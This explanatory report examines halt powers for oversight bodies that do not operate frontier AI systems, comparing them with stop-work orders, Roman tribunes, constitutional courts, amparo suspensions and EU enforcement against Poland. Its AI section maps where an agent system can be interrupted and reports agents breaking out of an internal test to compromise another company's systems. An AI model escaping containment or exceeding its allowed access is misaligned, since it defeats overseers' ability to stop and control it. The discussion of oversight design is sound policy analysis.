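# Powers to Halt Frontier AI for Oversight Bodies That Do Not Run the Systems

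## What does it mean to halt something without running it?

A halt power is the authority to order an activity to stop, but not to decide what happens in its place. Building inspectors have one over construction sites, aviation regulators have one over aircraft, and in the Roman Republic the tribunes of the plebs could veto acts of a state they did not govern. Legislators and researchers now propose giving similar powers over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to bodies that would neither train the models nor own the computers they depend on. In this report, the overseer is the body or official that holds a halt power, and the frontier developer is the company or state project that trains the models.

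An overseer of this kind does not need an opinion on how best to build a model, and it cannot use its power to take over development. Because it does not run the systems, it also cannot shut them down itself. Someone else has to carry out its orders, or at least decide that they are not worth defying.

### Halting, directing, advising, licensing and annulling

New York City's stop-work order is a familiar power to halt construction without designing the building or operating the equipment. When an inspector finds unsafe work or conditions on a building site, the city can stop all work there, only one kind of work, or the work in one area. Even during a full stop, the NYC Department of Buildings' *Stop Work Order* guidance allows the remedial work needed to make the site safe. This exception is sensible because hazards such as an unbraced wall remain dangerous after work stops. To get the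 order lifted, the contractor corrects the conditions listed in it, asks for a new inspection and pays any penalties. The order is therefore a suspension, a temporary halt that lasts until a stated date, condition or decision.

Choosing the floor plan would take a power to direct. A client who tells the builder to put up four storeys instead of six has that power, because the client's decision replaces the builder's. In practice, halting and directing are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The department's coordinator also tells the site's managers what steps would correct the hazard, and a contractor who wants to get back to work will take them. Any overseer that sets a restart condition (what the halted party must show before it may resume) gains some say over how the work continues. A condition that a wall be braced still leaves the building to the builder, but one that prescribed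 a new design for the upper floors would be a form of direction.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI companies, defines control as requiring identifiable people who can interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome, and who must answer for failing to do so. It does not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. According to the paper, independent evaluators of frontier AI can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, much as a surveyor can warn a buyer about cracked foundations but cannot prevent the purchase.

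Under a halt power, work can continue until the overseer intervenes, but work that needs a licence in advance, such as a building permit, cannot start until the authority approves it. A standstill rule, a legal duty not to proceed until an authority has cleared the step, has the same effect as a licence. New York treats the permit and the halt separately. If a contractor starts without a permit and receives a stop-work order, obtaining the permit does not lift the order. The order stands until the department rescinds it, and resuming early brings further penalties.

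Annulment removes the legal effect of something already done. When a court declares a will invalid, the estate passes as if the will had never existed. This works because a will exists to have legal effects. A court can also annul a demolition contract, but doing so does not restore a house that has already been demolished.

### Operational control over a frontier model

None of these powers gives an oversight body operational control, which is the practical ability to start, change or stop a system oneself through its hardware, credentials or staff.

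The eCFR's *General definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, define operational control of a flight as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the airline responsible for it on domestic flights. The pilot and the dispatcher, who follows the flight from the ground, are jointly responsible for the flight's planning, delay and release, and the dispatcher has to cancel or re-plan it if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely. A regulator can forbid a type of aircraft to fly, but someone at the airline still has to keep it on the ground. Defining operational control as authority works in aviation because the airline has both the authority and the aircraft. For AI, practical control matters more, because the party entitled to stop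 a model may have no connection to the party able to stop it.

A frontier model is the product of a training run, a computation that often lasts weeks or months, in which thousands of processors adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are saved as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Deployment means putting the model to use, either for customers (external deployment) or inside the developer (internal deployment), where it may write software or assist research long before any customer sees it. An order against release does not stop internal use, which can still harm people outside the company. The law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that in July 2026 about seven hundred AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of an internal test at OpenAI and compromised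 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a supervisor to be able to stop the start of a training run above a set amount of computing, the release of a model above a set level of capability, and the operation of agents outside a closed test environment.

Operational control begins with the developer, whose engineers hold the credentials to start and end a run and to connect the finished model to its users. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider also has some control, because it can close the account or shut down the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that these providers act as enforcers for regulators. It argues that they can tell, largely from non-confidential information they already have, whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used.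 This would let a provider identify the run it had to end, but not judge whether the run was dangerous.

Anyone else who holds the weights has operational control over that copy. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, an order to the developer affects only the developer's own machines. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

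Control splits further when the model works as an agent, because the model and the program that carries out its instructions often run on different firms' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt such a system.

| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions already issued |
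| Connections to tools and services | The firm using the agent | Other tools and routes the program may try |
| The server running the agent's program | The firm using the agent, or its cloud operator | The possibility of a restart elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with requests already sent |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover acquisition and not operation |
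| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Messages sent, payments made, records changed |

No single row of the table amounts to a complete stop. But the table describes agents in use, and a training run is simpler to halt because it is one large job, usually on machines that the developer or its cloud provider can shut down.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department had the authority to order the halt, but Anthropic's staff carried it out, and it reached far more users than the order required. An overseer that does not operate the systems gives up some control over the halt, including how much else stops with it.

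Perez also has some evidence that authority and technical capacity can be missing independently. He had two language models from rival laboratories code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked legal authority. Someone could have intervened, but no one clearly had the right to. Cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. The proportions deserve little weight because they rest on machine judgements about what might have happened, but the pattern is still hard to explain if authority and capacity are the same thing.

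### Nullity, sanction and denial

An order can halt an AI system only by making acts that defy it legally void, penalizing those who disobey, or denying them what they need to continue. Orders often combine these methods.

Nullity means that an act done in breach of the halt has no legal effect. Suppose a court suspends a town official and the law makes void whatever the official signs in the meantime. The official can still sign building permits, but a builder who relies on one has no valid permit, and a bank that knows this will not lend against it. Unlike annulment, nullity comes from a rule in place before the forbidden act, so nobody needs to bring a case to undo the act later. It also takes little effort from whoever imposed the halt, because other people enforce it by declining to treat the act as valid. Nullity works only on acts whose value depends on their being legally valid.

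A sanction leaves the forbidden act possible but penalizes it. A contractor who works through a New York stop-work order faces a civil penalty of $6,000 for the first offence and $12,000 for each later one, and the NYC Department of Buildings will not lift the order until the contractor has paid. Inspectors make surprise visits to halted sites to catch breaches. A builder who would lose $50,000 from a week's delay and thinks a visit unlikely has a reason to keep working. How well a sanction deters therefore depends on its size, the chance of detection, and what the offender gains by carrying on.

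Denial means that someone with operational control cuts the activity off, whether or not the party under the order agrees. For example, an electricity company disconnects the site, or a cloud provider closes the developer's account. Cloud, data-centre, chip and power companies that can do this to a developer are third-party operators. Because denial stops the activity directly rather than changing anyone's reasons for continuing it, it is the only one of these routes that can stop a party determined to go on. But an overseer with no operational control has to get the third-party operator to act, usually through an order backed by a sanction. Denial against a developer may therefore depend on the threat of a fine against its cloud provider. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June 2026 was not denial in this sense, because the company had operational control and chose to obey.

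### Four questions about any stop

Explaining how a halt takes effect does not settle who should use it or when. Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides these issues by treating a stop as a device, when it is also an institution that someone has to design. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping something.

- What can people technically stop, where, how quickly, and with what damage to others?
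- Who may order the stop, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence suffices? (The finding or event that entitles an overseer to halt is the trigger.)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting the stop?

These questions are all easy to answer for the red button beside an escalator. Pressing it stops the stairs at once, and usually safely. Anyone present may press it in an emergency. The evidence is a person visibly in trouble, and a passer-by's judgement is enough because seeing the danger takes no training.

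Even so, this arrangement can fail because people press the button needlessly or because nobody presses it. An emergency stop can throw riders off their feet, and London's railway byelaws make needless use an offence. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without touching the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.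 Two incidents cannot establish that the campaign made the difference, but the first shows that a machine may not be stopped promptly even when the button works, bystanders are clearly allowed to press it, the danger is obvious and many capable people are present.

The escalator also has the advantage that the person entitled to stop it can reach the button. An overseer of frontier AI would have the authority to halt a system but not operational control of it, and Perez's survey of AI laws found little that connects the two.

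Declaring an official's further acts void can stop the official, because those acts have effect only if they are legally valid. A training run continues whether or not it is legal, until someone who controls the machines stops it.

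## Which constitutions have let an overseer stop the state but not direct it?

Halt powers over governments, and the theory behind them, are much older than halt powers over technology companies. In *Spirit of Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving, which is the power to decide something on one's own authority or amend what someone else has decided, from the power of rejecting, which is only the power to annul another's decision. His example of the power of rejecting is the Roman tribune. Approval is not a further power, since a body that approves a measure it could have rejected is only declaring that it will not object.

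Montesquieu proposed letting some people reject laws but not make them, because he did not trust them with both powers. Hereditary nobles could reject tax laws but not write them, since they might bend those laws for their own profit. The king could reject bills, because a legislature he could not stop would soon strip him of his office. Montesquieu thought liberty would be lost if the king could also make laws.

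Montesquieu did not want the legislature to be able to stop the executive. He called the Roman tribunes' power "faulty" because it reached the carrying out of laws as well as their making. He argued that carrying out laws has natural limits and consists mostly of "momentary operations", so the legislature should examine afterwards how the government has applied the law. His argument is fair for an arrest or an order to a garrison, but much weaker for anything that takes months, such as a siege or a training run, where there is time to intervene and a later examination may come too late.

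In *The Tribunate*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes a body with no share in legislative or executive power and says that "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done". He thought that such a body becomes a tyranny when it takes over the executive power it should only restrain, or sets aside the laws it should protect. His remedy, which he admitted no government had tried, was for the law to suspend the body for fixed periods, short enough that abuses could not take root in its absence. Special commissions could recall it early. When the body returned, its officers would have only the powers the law gave them, not those their predecessors had accumulated.

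Rousseau worried much less about weakness, but the history of actual overseers gives little support to his claim that a tribunate, if it has any power at all, is never weaker than it should be.

### The Roman tribunes

According to Roman tradition, the plebeians, or common citizens, walked out of the city in 494 BC and returned only when the ruling families accepted tribunes to protect them. There were eventually ten tribunes, each serving for a year. Any one of them could forbid an act of a consul, the senate or a fellow tribune, a power called *intercessio*. Polybius's *The Histories*, written in the second century BC, reports that a single tribune's objection kept the senate from deciding a matter and could even keep it from meeting. *The Tribunate of the Plebs and the Decemvirate*, by the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, describes a right to stop administrators and courts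 at will. A tribune needed no evidence, but he had to be present, and the stop took effect immediately.

A tribune commanded no soldiers, so his power depended on other people's unwillingness to push past him. The plebeians had sworn an oath to protect their tribunes when they created the office. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* describes a law of 449 BC that added a penalty. Anyone who used violence against a tribune forfeited his life to Jupiter and his property to a temple. The law also covered the aediles, the tribunes' assistants, but higher magistrates sometimes imprisoned them, lawfully or not. Some Roman jurists took this as proof that only the oath made a person untouchable. If they were right, the plebeians' oath protected an officer better than the statute did.

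The crowd that backed the tribune was in Rome, and his protection did not extend far beyond the city. Citizens had no right of appeal more than a mile from Rome, and a tribune who accompanied the army came under the consuls' authority. Livy writes that in 460 BC a rumour spread that the consuls would march the army to Lake Regillus and hold an assembly there, where the men would vote as the consuls wished and repeal whatever the tribunes had carried. The tribunes could not have vetoed an assembly there. They promised to accept the senate's authority, and the senate decreed that the army should stay in Rome and that the tribunes should drop their bill for the year.

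Inside the city, the senate usually blocked a tribune by getting another tribune to veto him. Livy writes that in 416 BC a young senator argued that tribunes who had not proposed a popular bill gained no credit from it and might prefer the senate's favour. The senate's leaders then tried to persuade as many tribunes as they could to veto their colleagues. Rousseau believed that the senate had accepted an increase from five tribunes to ten because this made it easier to find one who would veto the others. When any member can halt alone, each extra member makes a halt easier to obtain, but also makes it easier for an interested party to win one over.

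The tribunate was also less purely negative than Rousseau made it. The historian Jochen Bleicken, summarizing Mommsen, lists its powers besides the veto: tribunes could convene the plebeian assembly and the senate, propose laws and bring prosecutions. The veto could not enact reforms, but tribunes could use it to put heavy pressure on those who refused them. Tradition has it that two tribunes, Licinius and Sextius, blocked the election of Rome's chief magistrates year after year from 376 BC, until the patricians agreed that one consul each year should be a plebeian.

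In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to take public land from rich occupiers and distribute it to the poor, and his colleague Marcus Octavius vetoed the bill. Plutarch says in *The Life of Tiberius Gracchus* that Octavius held a good deal of public land, and that Gracchus offered to use his own money to pay him for it, but Octavius refused. Gracchus then forbade all other magistrates to do any public business until the assembly had voted on his bill, put his seal on the treasury, and threatened disobedient judges with a penalty. The magistrates stopped work. According to Mommsen, the government accepted the inconvenience because Gracchus's year of office would soon end.

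Each tribune had now imposed a halt that the other could not lift. Gracchus asked the assembly to remove Octavius, and the thirty-five tribes voted in turn. After seventeen had voted for removal, one short of a majority, Gracchus paused the count and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius looked over at the landowners and told Gracchus to do as he pleased. The next tribe's vote removed Octavius, one of Gracchus's freedmen dragged him from the platform, and the land law passed.

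Plutarch calls the removal illegal but also records Gracchus's defence of it. Gracchus argued that a tribune who burned the naval arsenal would still be a tribune, though a bad one, but that one who took away the people's power to vote was no longer a tribune, because he had destroyed the source of his own office. Polybius gives this some support, since he says that tribunes must always act as the people decree. But a veto that the majority can remove protects nobody from the majority. A senator, Titus Annius, asked Gracchus whether he would also depose a tribune who came to Annius's aid against him, and Gracchus, normally a ready speaker, had no answer.

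When Gracchus sought a second term, a group of senators and their attendants clubbed him and more than three hundred of his supporters to death. A fellow tribune struck the first blow. Gracchus was as sacrosanct as Octavius had been, but his attackers no longer respected this, and the crowd had fled.

Rome's office of tribune lasted for centuries, although politicians kept looking for ways round its veto. The dictator Sulla cut the veto back in 81 BC, and the consuls of 70 BC restored it. In 63 BC, Cicero complained in *On the Agrarian Law* that a tribune's bill would have excluded the tribunes' veto in advance. Then in 23 BC the senate gave the tribunes' powers to Augustus, who already commanded the armies. From then on the emperor could both direct the state and forbid anyone else to act, the combination Rousseau feared.

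### The Justicia of Aragon

In the kingdom of Aragon, in north-eastern Spain, a judge called the Justicia held the power to halt the state. His court in Zaragoza protected the *fueros*, the kingdom's chartered law, against both royal officials and private lords. From 1442 the king could not dismiss him at will. The court had two main writs, and it could issue either one on application, without first hearing the official's side.

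The *firma* protected people who were still at liberty. Someone who feared an unlawful act against his person or property gave security that he would answer in court, and the Justicia then forbade officials to touch either until a court had decided the dispute. *Manifestación* was for prisoners. The Justicia's officers took the prisoner from whoever held him and lodged him in a separate gaol, where his captors could not torture him. The original judge went on trying the case and could still convict, so the writ separated custody from judgment. It did not rely wholly on obedience, because the Justicia had operational control over the prisoner once he was in the Justicia's gaol.

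The case of Antonio Pérez, a former secretary of Philip II of Spain, tested the limits of *manifestación*. Wanted over a political murder, Pérez escaped from Castile to Aragon in 1590 and claimed its protection. The king could not reach him through the ordinary courts, so in May 1591 the Inquisition, which claimed its own jurisdiction over heresy, demanded him. The Justicia's court handed him over, but a riot in Zaragoza forced the Inquisition to return him. When officials tried to move him again in September, rioters freed him and he fled to France.

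Philip sent an army. The new Justicia, Juan de Lanuza, who had succeeded his father in September 1591, declared its entry a breach of the *fueros* and called on the kingdom to resist, but few men came. The army entered Zaragoza in November, and on 20 December Philip had Lanuza beheaded without a trial.

The ruling against the army may well have been correct in law, but the court could not make the soldiers obey it, because they took their orders from Philip. He let the office survive, but in 1592 the Aragonese parliament accepted that he could remove the Justicia at will. The writs continued for another century under judges who knew the king could dismiss them. Philip V abolished the office in 1707, along with the rest of the *fueros*.

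### Kelsen's negative legislator and the German interim order

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped to draft his country's 1920 constitution and sat on its Constitutional Court, made the power to stop laws a routine part of lawmaking. In a 1928 essay on the judicial guarantee of the constitution, he conceded to his critics that a court legislates when it annuls a statute. Annulment is as general as enactment but removes a law instead of adding one, so he called such a court a negative legislator. He argued that it remains a court because the constitution largely determines what it must strike down, whereas a parliament chooses fairly freely what to enact. This argument depends on the constitution being precise. Kelsen warned that if its text referred merely to "justice" or "equality", judges could annul any law they disliked, and power would shift from parliament to the court.

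Annulling a statute leaves a gap in the law. The Austrian constitution let the court postpone the effect of its ruling, at first by up to six months, so that parliament could fill the gap. A 1929 amendment added that annulment would normally restore the provisions the statute had repealed. Kelsen later acknowledged that this was positive legislation, since the court's ruling now put rules into force. An overseer that can only reject can therefore still choose an outcome if rejection revives a known alternative.

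The Austrian court lost its power even though no one openly defied its rulings. In 1933, after several judges close to the governing party had resigned, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss's government decreed that certain of the remaining judges could sit only if all the seats in their group were filled. This left the court without a quorum, so it could not strike down the decree. The Roman plebs had guarded against a similar danger in 449 BC when, according to Livy, they made leaving the people without tribunes a crime punishable by scourging and beheading.

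Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which began work in 1951, can annul statutes, as Kelsen proposed, and can also suspend measures before it decides a case. Section 32 of the statute governing the court allows an interim order when one is urgently needed to avert serious harm or for another weighty reason of the common good. Unless the claim is plainly hopeless, the judges generally set aside the question of who will win. They compare the harm that would result if they refused the order and later found the measure unconstitutional with the harm that would result if they granted it and later found the measure valid. They grant the order if the first harm would be greater.

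The court can issue an order very quickly. On 26 March 2021, the day the upper house of parliament approved a law allowing the European Union to borrow for its pandemic recovery fund, the court told the federal president not to sign it. In April the judges fully compared the harms of delaying the law and of letting it proceed, found that delay threatened the greater harm, and allowed the president to sign. The halt had lasted a few weeks and did not prevent the law from being enacted. The order was easy to obey because a German statute cannot enter into force without the president's signature, so only one person had to refrain from acting.

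The statute limits the judges' power to issue interim orders. In a particularly urgent case, three judges can issue one without the full panel, but they must be unanimous, and the order lapses after a month unless the full panel confirms it. Other interim orders expire after six months, and renewing them requires a two-thirds majority. A party to the case can usually object and get a hearing, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

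The court has no police of its own, and its best-known rebuff came over an order that required action. In March 2018 it told the town of Wetzlar to let a far-right party use the municipal hall, as lower courts had already ruled. The town kept the hall closed, and the date of the rally passed. Withholding a signature is enough to hold up a statute, but the party could not meet in the hall unless the town opened it.

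### The suspension order in Mexican amparo

Mexico gives a similar power to ordinary federal judges, in cases brought by anyone affected by an official act. The procedure, called *amparo* ("protection"), began in the state of Yucatán in 1841 and became part of federal law in 1847. The claimant asks a judge to rule that the act violates constitutional rights. The judge can suspend the act before ruling, because the ruling may come too late to help.

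Under the Amparo Act of 2013, a judge can suspend the challenged act in two steps. When admitting the claim, normally within a day, the judge decides whether to grant a provisional suspension, which preserves the existing situation until a hearing a few days later. At that hearing the judge may grant a definitive suspension, which lasts only until judgment in the main case. If the act threatens death, torture or deportation, the judge must suspend it immediately, even without a request. In other cases the claimant must request the suspension, and the judge must find that it would not harm the public interest and weigh that interest against how well founded the claim appears.

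If the suspension could injure someone else, the claimant must also post security to cover the damage. For example, if a neighbour challenges a developer's building permit and turns out to be wrong, the developer may be compensated. The claimant, who is best placed to know whether the complaint is frivolous, therefore has to risk money on it. However, a poor claimant with a good case may be unable to post the security.

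On paper, an official who disobeys a suspension faces three to nine years in prison and loses the post. The official can challenge a provisional suspension within two days, and the higher court must decide within 48 hours. The Act also lets a judge provisionally restore a right the claimant has already lost, where possible. Such an order goes beyond halting because it requires the authority to undo something.

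Amparo traditionally protects only the person who sues, but this limit has been hard to keep in practice. In March 2021 a Mexican federal judge suspended a new electricity law two days after its publication. Exempting only the company that had sued would have given it an advantage over its competitors, so he suspended the law for the whole market. In June 2024 Congress narrowed this check on its own laws by amending the Amparo Act to forbid suspensions with general effect, though judges can still suspend a law for the person who sues. Later that year, Mexican authorities refused to obey court orders suspending an overhaul of the judiciary.

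### The Polish veto and the price of a stop

All of these designs made stopping the state burdensome or temporary in some way, but the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth did neither. Its parliament, the Sejm, required unanimity, and under the *liberum veto* any single deputy could end the session by calling out his objection. This defeated the bill under discussion and everything the session had already passed. The deputy did not have to give a reason, and no court could review his veto.

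A deputy first broke up a session in this way in 1652. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. Foreign governments that wanted Poland weak had to bribe only one deputy, which was much cheaper than winning a majority. Montesquieu wrote at the time that Poland's laws aimed at the independence of individuals and produced "the oppression of the whole".

The veto contributed to Poland's collapse, along with weak kings and powerful neighbours. It kept the state from reforming its army or treasury, because those reforms also required a unanimous Sejm. Poles could get round the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league whose Sejm decided by majority, but that was an emergency device. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of the country.

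| Design | Source of force | How long a stop lasted | What could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman tribune's veto | Oath and law protecting his person, with a crowd to enforce them | While he maintained it, within his year of office | No appeal; the assembly removed Octavius in 133 BC |
| Justicia's writs | The *fueros*, and for prisoners a separate gaol | Until a court decided the case | The king's army in 1591, and his power of dismissal from 1592 |
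| Kelsen's annulment | The statute loses its validity | Permanently, sometimes after a delay | Constitutional amendment |
| German interim order | Officials' legal duty to obey the court | Up to six months, renewable by two-thirds of the judges | The court itself, on objection or in its final ruling |
| Amparo suspension | Prison and loss of office for disobedience | Days if provisional, until judgment if definitive | A higher federal court |
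| *Liberum veto* | The Sejm's rule of unanimity | Permanently, for everything passed in the session | Nothing in an ordinary Sejm; a confederation could vote by majority |

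## Why do officials stop when their later acts would be void?

Most of the overseers in those constitutions had no one under their command who could enforce a halt, yet officials often obeyed them. One reason is that few official acts have any effect unless other people act on them. If a taxpayer ignores a tax office's demand, for example, a judge has to order enforcement, and then a bank has to move the money or a bailiff has to take the car. The judge, bank and bailiff do this because they believe the demand is valid.

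If a court suspends a tax demand, the tax office can keep sending reminders, but the judge will refuse to order enforcement. The taxpayer's bank will also refuse to hand over the money, because a bank that releases a customer's money without lawful authority may have to reimburse the customer. A treasury cashier who receives a suspended payment order has much the same reason to refuse, particularly where the law makes cashiers personally liable for unlawful payments.

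Arrests are harder to stop by making an official's acts void. Police can seize someone and hold him overnight on a void warrant, and its invalidity matters only when a jailer or judge asks to see it. In every case, voiding an official's acts works only if third parties know about the suspension and fear the consequences of ignoring it more than they fear the official.

### Void and voidable acts

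A void act never has legal effect, whereas a voidable act has full effect until someone with the authority sets it aside. Suppose a mayor dismisses a teacher. If the mayor has no power over teachers, the dismissal is void and the school still owes the teacher her salary. If the mayor has the power but skipped a compulsory hearing, many legal systems treat the dismissal as voidable, and a teacher who misses the deadline for challenging it has lost her job. An official who defies a halt therefore has more to gain if the resulting acts are only voidable, because they stand unless somebody challenges them in time.

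Even when an act is void, someone has to declare it so. A void dismissal letter looks the same as a valid one, and the mayor and the teacher will each read the law in their own favour. Kelsen concluded that no legal act is null by itself. He thought that what lawyers call nullity is an annulment backdated to the day of the act.

A void order can still have practical effect for as long as people believe it is valid. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by making orders that froze the assets of terrorism suspects. The Treasury asked the court to wait before formally quashing the orders while Parliament passed a new law. The banks would probably have kept the accounts frozen during the delay, even though the orders would still have been invalid. Most of the judges refused because they did not want to obscure the effect of their ruling.

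Some courts cannot declare an act void. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987) that national courts have no power to declare the acts of European institutions invalid. If they could, the same decision might be void in Hamburg and valid in Lyon. A national judge who thinks such an act is invalid has to refer the question to the Court of Justice, which can take more than a year to answer.

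### The ban on paying state aid early

State aid is public money, or another advantage such as a tax break or a loan guarantee, that favours some companies over others. Under the standstill rule in Article 108(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a government that plans to grant aid must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may not put the measure into effect until the Commission reaches a final decision. But if the Commission takes no decision within two months of a complete notification, the government can give notice that it will proceed, and may do so unless the Commission decides within another fifteen working days.

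The leading case on governments that do not wait for the Commission's clearance concerned French fisheries. In 1984, while the Commission was investigating French aid to the fishing industry, the government told it about a planned decree that would impose charges to fund fisheries committees and a marine research institute. France adopted the decree on 31 December and set the rates by an order in April 1985, but the Commission did not close the relevant part of its investigation until October. Two trade associations, one of them for salmon dealers and processors, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the order. The Conseil asked the European Court whether acting early affected the order's validity, and whether the Commission's later clearance made any difference.

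In *Fédération Nationale du Commerce Extérieur des Produits Alimentaires v French Republic* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that breaching the standstill affects the validity of the acts that put the aid into effect, and that later clearance does not repair them. Otherwise, a government that ignored the rule would do as well as one that obeyed it. The Court left the exact form of invalidity to national law but required national courts to draw all the necessary consequences, including recovery of money already paid and, where appropriate, interim measures.

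A judge who applies this rule asks whether a payment is state aid and whether the Commission has cleared it, not whether the subsidy is a good idea. Suppose a government pays an airline €10 million without telling the Commission, and a rival airline sues. If the payment is aid and the Commission has not cleared it, the judge treats the grant as invalid and can order the airline to return the money. Only the Commission can decide whether the aid is compatible with the common market, and it has to examine that question before it can declare the aid illegal, even if the government failed to notify it. The national judge therefore has something close to a pure halt power, while the Commission, which judges subsidies on their merits, has to rely on others to enforce the standstill.

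The European Court of Justice held in *SFEI and others v La Poste and others* (1996) that a national court may go on hearing such a case while the Commission is still considering the aid. Derenne and Jouve, who write on state-aid law, add that national authorities must recover aid paid in breach of the notification rule even if the Commission has made no final decision.

The rule can also hurt people who deal with the government. Rotterdam's port authority guaranteed a loan to an aerospace company without notifying the Commission. When the company failed to repay, the lender, Residex, demanded the money from the port authority. Two Dutch courts refused to enforce the guarantee because they considered it void, and in 2011 the European Court confirmed that national courts may cancel such a guarantee if no milder measure would restore competition. A lender who knows of the case has good reason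 to ask for the Commission's clearance before paying out.

Once the recipient has the money, however, the remedy can be fairly mild. In 2008, the European Court ruled on subsidies to a French book exporter. It held that if the Commission has since approved the aid, EU law requires the recipient to pay only interest for the time it held the money unlawfully. National law may require more. An airline that received its €10 million a year early would owe €400,000 at 4 per cent interest. Court enforcement also depends on a competitor, or someone else with the right to sue, finding out about the payment.

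### Felling trees and digging coal

Two disputes between Poland and the European Court of Justice concerned physical work rather than payments. In the first, the European Commission sued Poland over logging in Białowieża, an ancient forest in eastern Poland that EU law protects, and asked for an immediate halt. According to the Court's order in *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017), the Court's Vice-President provisionally granted the request on 27 July 2017, before Poland had submitted its arguments. The logging continued, and on 13 September the Commission asked the Court to add a financial penalty for disobedience.

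Poland argued that it had to remove trees weakened by a beetle outbreak because they endangered people, including mushroom pickers. On 20 November the Court upheld the ban but allowed felling that was strictly necessary for public safety. If Poland broke the order, it would have to pay at least €100,000 a day, according to the Court's press release *Poland must immediately cease its active forest management operations* (2017). ClientEarth, an environmental law group, noted in *Polish authorities face fines of €100,000 per day over illegal Bialowieza logging* (2017) that the Court had never before attached financial consequences at this stage of a case. The news report *Poland faces 100,000 euros a day fine if it continues logging* explains that the penalty was not automatic, because Poland had fifteen days to prove its compliance, after which the Commission could ask the Court to find a breach.

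The heavy logging machines reportedly left the forest soon after the November order, and the Court never imposed the penalty. Its final judgment, in April 2018, condemned the logging but did not fine Poland. The threat of a penalty may well have stopped the logging, although Poland also changed its prime minister in December and its environment minister in January. Loggers had already felled trees between July and November, before the threat.

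The second dispute was over Turów, an open-cast mine near the Czech and German borders that supplies a power station with lignite, a low-grade coal. Poland had extended the mine's permit by six years without an environmental impact assessment, and the Czech Republic sued. On 21 May 2021 the Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to stop mining immediately. The Polish government refused, arguing that a halt would threaten energy security because the power station produced about 7 per cent of the country's electricity (Malay Mail, 2021).

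In June the Czechs asked for a penalty of €5 million a day. On 20 September the Vice-President set one of €500,000 a day, after finding it "unequivocally clear" that Poland had not complied, as quoted in *Poland fined €500,000 per day for not complying with EU order* (Notes from Poland, 2021). The Polish government replied that it would neither stop mining nor pay, according to CEJE, a centre for European law in Geneva.

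Poland did pay, because the Commission could deduct the penalty from EU money due to it. The EU's environment commissioner, Virginijus Sinkevičius, had said in *Answer given by Mr Sinkevičius on behalf of the European Commission* that any unpaid amount would also attract interest, and that he saw no need for other measures. The penalty ran for 137 days, until the two countries settled the case on 3 February 2022, and the Commission deducted about €68.5 million. Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt, but the Court rejected this on 22 January 2026. According to its press release *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026), a judge can lift such a penalty for the future but cannot cancel what a state already owes.

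The mine never stopped. Because the penalty was not backdated to May, Poland's defiance cost it about €265,000 a day on average, which the government may have found an acceptable price for 7 per cent of the country's electricity. The Court could make Poland pay because the money had to pass through the Commission, which could transfer less. No intermediary could withhold the mine's coal from the power station in the same way. Nullity is weakest against physical work like this. If a court had declared the mine's permit void, its lenders or insurers might have become nervous, but the mine could still have dug coal and the power station could still have burned it.

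### Mexico's suspended judicial reform

Even an act that depends entirely on legal recognition can go ahead despite a suspension. In September 2024 the Mexican Congress approved a constitutional reform to have voters elect all of the country's judges. On 13 September a federal judge in Colima provisionally suspended its publication. Two days later President Andrés Manuel López Obrador signed the decree for publication, with President-elect Claudia Sheinbaum as a witness, as Energía a Debate reported in *Publica AMLO reforma judicial pese a suspensión de un juez federal*. The reform could not take effect until the official gazette published it, but the gazette belongs to the executive and published the decree the day he signed it.

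In October another judge, Nancy Juárez Salas, gave Sheinbaum, by then president, and the gazette's director 24 hours to remove the decree, and warned them of the penalties for disobeying a suspension. Mexico News Daily reports in *Sheinbaum refuses judge's order to withdraw judicial reform* that Sheinbaum refused, arguing that a judge is not above the people, that the order had no legal basis, and that Congress had ordered the publication. The threat of prison meant little without a prosecutor willing to bring charges, and according to the newspaper *Reforma*, federal prosecutors under López Obrador had not pursued officials who defied court orders.

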